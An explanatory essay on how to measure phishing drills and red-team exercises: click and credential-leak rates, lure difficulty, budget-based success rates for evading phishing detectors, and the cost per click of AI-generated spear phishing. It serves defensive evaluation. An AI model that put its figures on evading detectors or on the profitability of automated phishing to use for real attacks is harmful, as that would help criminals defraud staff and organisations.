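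The same formula applies to one person who receives n messages, and the San Diego data can be used to check it. On average, 12.7 per cent of recipients there clicked on a drill message, and each employee received about seven and a half messages. If every decision had been independent, about 64 per cent of staff would have clicked at least once over the eight rounds. The actual figure was 56 per cent, probably because some people clicked repeatedly while others were consistently careful. The formula's estimate was eight percentage points too high, but it was much closer than the first month's figure of 9.7 per cent. A company that runs one drill a year and finds that 10 per cent of staff click therefore cannot conclude that the other 90 per cent are safe.

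### How hard the message is to recognise

The San Diego study also shows how much a click rate depends on the lure, or the story in the message. The drills used ten messages, each sent to thousands of people.

| Lure | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 4,931 | 1.8% |
| Login to an account | 12,720 | 1.9% |
| Benefits enrolment | 14,691 | 7.6% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 15,683 | 9.0% |
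| Medical file on OneDrive | 18,438 | 9.2% |
| Docusign request | 23,526 | 9.6% |
| Building evacuation | 17,359 | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 17,676 | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 4,954 | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 17,923 | 30.8% |

The vacation message got 17 times as many clicks per recipient as the Outlook message. Training had a much smaller effect. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned staff to four kinds of training or to none, and the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average. A hospital that used the vacation lure one year and the Outlook lure the next could therefore report a large improvement even if its staff had learned nothing.

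For the same reason, a fair comparison between AI and people gives both writers the same topics, or assigns many topics at random.

NIST's Phish Scale rates how difficult a phishing message is to recognise. A rater first counts the cues that could reveal the deception, such as spelling mistakes, a strange sender address or pressure to act quickly. The rater then scores how well the premise fits the recipients' situation. The fit score is higher if the message imitates a real workplace process, is relevant to people's jobs, matches current events or makes them worry about the consequences of ignoring it. The score is lower if staff have recently had training or a warning about that kind of message. A message with few cues and a close fit is rated very difficult to recognise, and one with many cues and a poor fit is rated least difficult.

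These ratings predict behaviour to some extent. In one field trial, click rates rose from 7 per cent for easy messages to 15 per cent for hard ones. That roughly twofold difference is far smaller than the range between the San Diego lures, so a company should still report which messages it sent.

Language models make the scale harder to apply. A rater can score a conventional drill once, because everyone gets the same email, but in Braunschweig over 3,000 people got different emails. A team could ask several raters to score a random sample from every group without telling them who wrote each message. The ratings should help explain a difference in clicks, but testers shouldn't use them to adjust the difference away, because an attacker would use the model precisely to write messages that are harder to recognise.

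### Leaked credentials and reports

*Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, September 2026) reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks by Pistachio, a company that sells phishing simulations. Pistachio argues for measuring leaked credentials and reports as well as clicks. It sent the 2.47 million simulations to 1,288 organisations in 12 months, but according to its *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, the findings come from the 648 organisations with a complete record for the year, which had 123,692 users.

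On their first simulation, 1.57 per cent of users gave away credentials. At that rate, one message sent to everyone in a company of 500 would yield about eight sets of login details. Over the year, the share of users who clicked at least once ranged from 26 per cent in one department to 41 per cent in another, although the messages were about equally difficult. An attacker who can choose a department may therefore do better than the company's average click rate suggests.

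The analysis also compares organisations at different points in their training programmes. *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that clicks and leaks rose until the sixth month, when half of the simulations were hard. By the twelfth month, with a similar share of hard simulations, clicks had fallen by 27 per cent from that peak and leaks by 41 per cent. Pistachio attributes the earlier rise to harder and more frequent tests. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to record difficulty alongside every click rate.

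The evidence that staff became more resilient is weaker. The groups of users measured at each stage overlapped but were not identical, and there was no untrained group for comparison. Users also received fewer simulations on average at the twelfth month (2.8) than at the sixth (3.5). If the company counted the share of users who clicked at each stage, sending fewer simulations would by itself have lowered that share.

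Pistachio puts particular weight on reports. The number of reports per click rose from 1.3 at three months to 1.8 at twelve, which Pistachio describes as a shift towards vigilance. But reports fell by 19 per cent after the sixth month, and the ratio kept rising only because clicks fell faster. A company where one person clicks and two report has a better ratio than one where 10 click and 15 report, but the second may discover the attack sooner.

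For defenders, the time of the first useful report matters more than the ratio. If someone reports the message before anyone gives away a password, and the security desk acts at once, the attack may fail no matter how many people would have clicked later. A drill should therefore record the times of the first click, the first leaked password, the first report and the removal of the remaining copies. These times would also provide evidence for the last stage of the calculation, which a click rate leaves out.

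### Success rates for attacks on models

A success rate for attacks on a model needs similar detail. Suppose a tester alters 200 phishing pages to get them past a detector. The detector accepts 120 of them, but only 80 of these still work and look right in a browser. For 50 of those 80, the company's monitoring detects the repeated attempts and blocks the tester before the page can be used. The tester could report a success rate of 60, 40 or 15 per cent, depending on the definition of success.

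A published rate should come with at least the following:

- **Access:** what the tester knew about the model, and whether the model returned a score, a decision or nothing.
- **Tries:** how many attempts the tester made per target, including those during preparation on a copy of the model.
- **Cost:** the hours of skilled work, the computing costs and anything the tester had to buy.
- **Working input:** how many of the altered inputs still served the attacker's purpose, and how the tester checked.
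- **Detection:** whether defenders noticed, at which attempt, and what they did. If nobody was watching, the report should state that.

An attacker's chance of success can depend heavily on the number of attempts. If an attack works on 2 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, even though a developer could describe the same model as resisting 98 per cent of attacks. Attempts may not be independent, however. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a failed attack unchanged won't help.

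A test with no successes also does not rule out a serious risk. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers should therefore base the number of attempts on how many a real attacker could make before defenders responded.

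Evasion success can be reported as a curve over the attacker's budget instead of as a single rate. Allagan and colleagues calculated the lowest-cost changes that would get phishing sites past a detector. They define the evasion survival rate S(B) as the share of detected sites that an attacker with budget B can't get through. In their main test, 31 per cent of the sites could evade detection for one unit of cost, and at least half could for two. The detectors were the same at both budgets, so a success rate means little unless the budget is reported with it.

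Allagan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which kinds of features the detector uses but can't see its internals, training data or confidence scores. However, their calculation queries the model as often as necessary to find the cheapest evasion, and they acknowledge that an attacker with limited queries might miss it. Because nobody built the altered sites, the results also can't show whether a defender would notice them.

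Sinha and colleagues recommend that red teams use randomised tests and vary the conditions, since AI systems can behave unpredictably. The spread of results helps show how much the configuration matters. If an attack succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts under every configuration, a company should expect it to work sometimes whichever one it uses. If the rate is 80 per cent under one configuration and zero under another, the company may be able to fix the problem by changing a setting.

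### Comparing the same attack with and without AI

To measure what AI adds, a red team needs a comparison in which little else changes. Two teams could pursue the same goal against the same defences with equal time and access, one with AI and the other without. Alternatively, one team could work under both conditions in random order. Testing DARPA's hypothesis for SABER requires this kind of comparison.

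The Braunschweig experiment comes close for one stage. Among people with public information online, the click rate for the model's personalised messages was 1.8 times the rate for generic ones, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1.2 to 2.5. The personalised messages therefore almost certainly got more clicks there, but the improvement could have been modest or much larger.

The ratio between the two click rates is more likely to carry over to a real attack than either rate alone. For example, a warning to staff would probably reduce clicks on both kinds of message. But the ratio applies only to the stage measured. If personalised messages doubled the number of clicks, but the people who clicked were half as likely to enter a password, the attacker would get no more passwords. The comparison should therefore continue to the last stage that the exercise can safely include.

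### Cost per success

Criminals also care about what each success costs. Heiding and colleagues estimate this with a simple model. The expected revenue from one email is:

r = m × p × q

Here m is the money from a successful attack, p is the chance of a click and q is the chance that a click leads to money. The attacker's costs are the time spent on the email, at an hourly wage, plus a few cents for computing and web domains. Heiding and colleagues take m as $136, from an industry estimate, and p from their experiment with volunteers. They found no credible estimate of q, so they borrowed low, middle and high conversion rates of 0.6, 2.35 and 7.9 per cent from legitimate marketing.

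With the middle value and an average US wage of $34.55 an hour, their figures imply the following costs:

| | Human experts | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cost per email | $17.29 | $0.63 |
| Cost per click | $31.91 | $1.16 |
| Cost per click that leads to money | about $1,360 | about $49 |

Each success brings in $136, so the automated attacker makes a profit and the experts lose money. Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They also estimate building the software takes 260 hours, or about $16,120 of an engineer's time. To recover this cost, an attacker with low wage costs would have to target 2,832 people at the high value of q, 9,878 at the middle value and 45,860 at the low value.

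The comparison with experts is less fair than it looks because the table combines the cost of individual emails with the click rate of a shared one. The experts' click rate comes from one email that the team sent to everyone in the group, but the cost model assumes 30 minutes of work for each recipient. Spreading that half-hour over 24 people would lower the cost per click to about $1.35, close to the AI's $1.16. Heiding and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a shared email would not suit a larger and more varied audience. But experts who spent half an hour on every recipient might also have got more clicks.

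The estimated profits also depend on the volunteers' high click rate. If we replace 54 per cent with the 10.4 per cent from Braunschweig and keep everything else the same, the automated attacker's profit of about $66 an hour at US wages becomes a loss of about $18. At low wages the attack remains profitable, but the attacker needs about 66,000 targets instead of 9,878 to recover the cost of the software. The value of q could easily be wrong by as much, because the behaviour of people buying food online tells us little about how criminals turn a stolen password into money. Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time this last step takes, and acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high because of it.

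The Braunschweig study reports direct costs, but its figures don't match. In the introduction, Czybik and colleagues give a cost of $0.03 per email and a budget of $150 for 3,310 people, which is about $0.045 each. The detailed calculation later in the paper supports the lower figure. It adds $20 for web searches to about $100 for 50 hours on a rented graphics processor, for a total of $120 for 4,010 emails, or about $0.03 each. The paper doesn't break down the $150, so $120 for 4,010 emails is the better figure to use.

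On that basis, the 330 clicks on the model's personalised messages cost about 30 cents each. At the US wage that Heiding and colleagues use, the researcher's time writing messages by hand would cost about $17 per click. A generic message, at almost no cost, would have drawn about 186 clicks from the same recipients, based on the generic click rate for people with public information. Each of the model's roughly 144 additional clicks therefore cost about 70 cents.

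These figures leave out the cost of building the software and sending the messages, but the gap between cents and dollars is large enough that somewhat higher costs would not reverse it. The uncertainty about a click's value matters more, because paying 70 cents for an additional click makes money if one click in 50 leads to $136 but loses money if only one in 500 does.

### Checking against incidents

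Records of real attacks can also help check whether an exercise's results are plausible. TechRadar's *Phishing clicks nearly tripled in 2024 as criminals aim for smarter attacks* cites data from the security company Netskope showing that 8.4 of every 1,000 workers clicked a link in a phishing email in 2024, up from 2.9 the year before. That is less than 1 per cent, while most of the San Diego drill messages got clicks from 7 to 31 per cent of recipients.

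The two kinds of rate have different denominators. Everyone counted in a drill received the message, but many of Netskope's 1,000 workers may have received no convincing phishing. A low rate among them can therefore reflect good filters or a lack of attacks as well as careful staff. For a closer comparison, an organisation could use its own records to find how many recipients followed links in real phishing messages discovered after delivery, then compare the result with a drill that used similar lures, although this would still miss attacks that nobody discovered.

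Incident data can also show that the click rate is the wrong thing to compare. Czybik and colleagues cite a report by Barracuda Networks, another security company, in which spear phishing made up 0.1 per cent of phishing emails but was linked to 66 per cent of data breaches. Taken literally, each spear phishing email was nearly 2,000 times as likely to lead to a breach as each generic one. If personalisation multiplied clicks by about 1.8, it can't explain a difference that large. Criminals probably also choose more valuable victims for spear phishing and work harder after the click, and the breach figures may be unreliable. A drill that sends personalised messages to randomly chosen staff reproduces the personalisation, but not the choice of victims or the work after the click.

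The closest comparison would use real attackers' own success rates, as DeepPhish tried to do with criminals' web addresses. Its difficulties show that a good comparison needs a similar number of attempts from each set of addresses, against a detector that has seen neither. Without those conditions, a red team can still use real incidents to check its ranking of which lures work best. If its drills find that payment requests work better than password resets, but investigators find the reverse, the drill messages may be unrealistic.

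### Security theatre

More careful measurement doesn't settle whether red teaming deserves the trust that companies and governments place in it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed industry cases and research papers and found little agreement about what AI red teaming is. The exercises differed in their targets, testers, resources and handling of results, and their purpose was often vague. Feffer and colleagues accept that the practice can be useful, but argue that presenting it as the answer to every risk verges on security theatre, or measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

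Three of the paper's five authors later helped write the main reply, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. In it, Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams can get the missing structure from cybersecurity, including written rules of engagement, explicit threat models and procedures for disclosing flaws. They also advise teams to estimate before an exercise how valuable each AI system is to the organisation and how likely an attacker is to exploit it. These steps deal well with vague purposes and missing records, but they can't make a small exercise representative, and a detailed threat model may make a weak result look more authoritative than it is.

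Another reply is that red teams look for weaknesses and can be useful without measuring a success rate. Microsoft's team distinguishes its work from benchmarking for this reason. One working attack on a mail filter shows that the filter needs attention, however many attempts came before it. The reply is convincing when a team finds a weakness, but not when a company cites an exercise that found none as proof of safety. That claim is about how often attacks succeed, so supporting it requires knowing the number of attempts, the attackers' skill and access, and the defences they faced.

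Phishing drills are open to the same criticism, since a company can lower its click rate by choosing an easier lure. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for teams to answer about each exercise, including what decisions the results will inform. A company could go further and write down in advance how it would respond to each result, because an exercise that can't change what the company does is theatre, even if its statistics are perfect. For example, it might decide to require a second check on payments if any test message leads to an approved transfer, and to replace its filter if more than a fifth of the messages get through.
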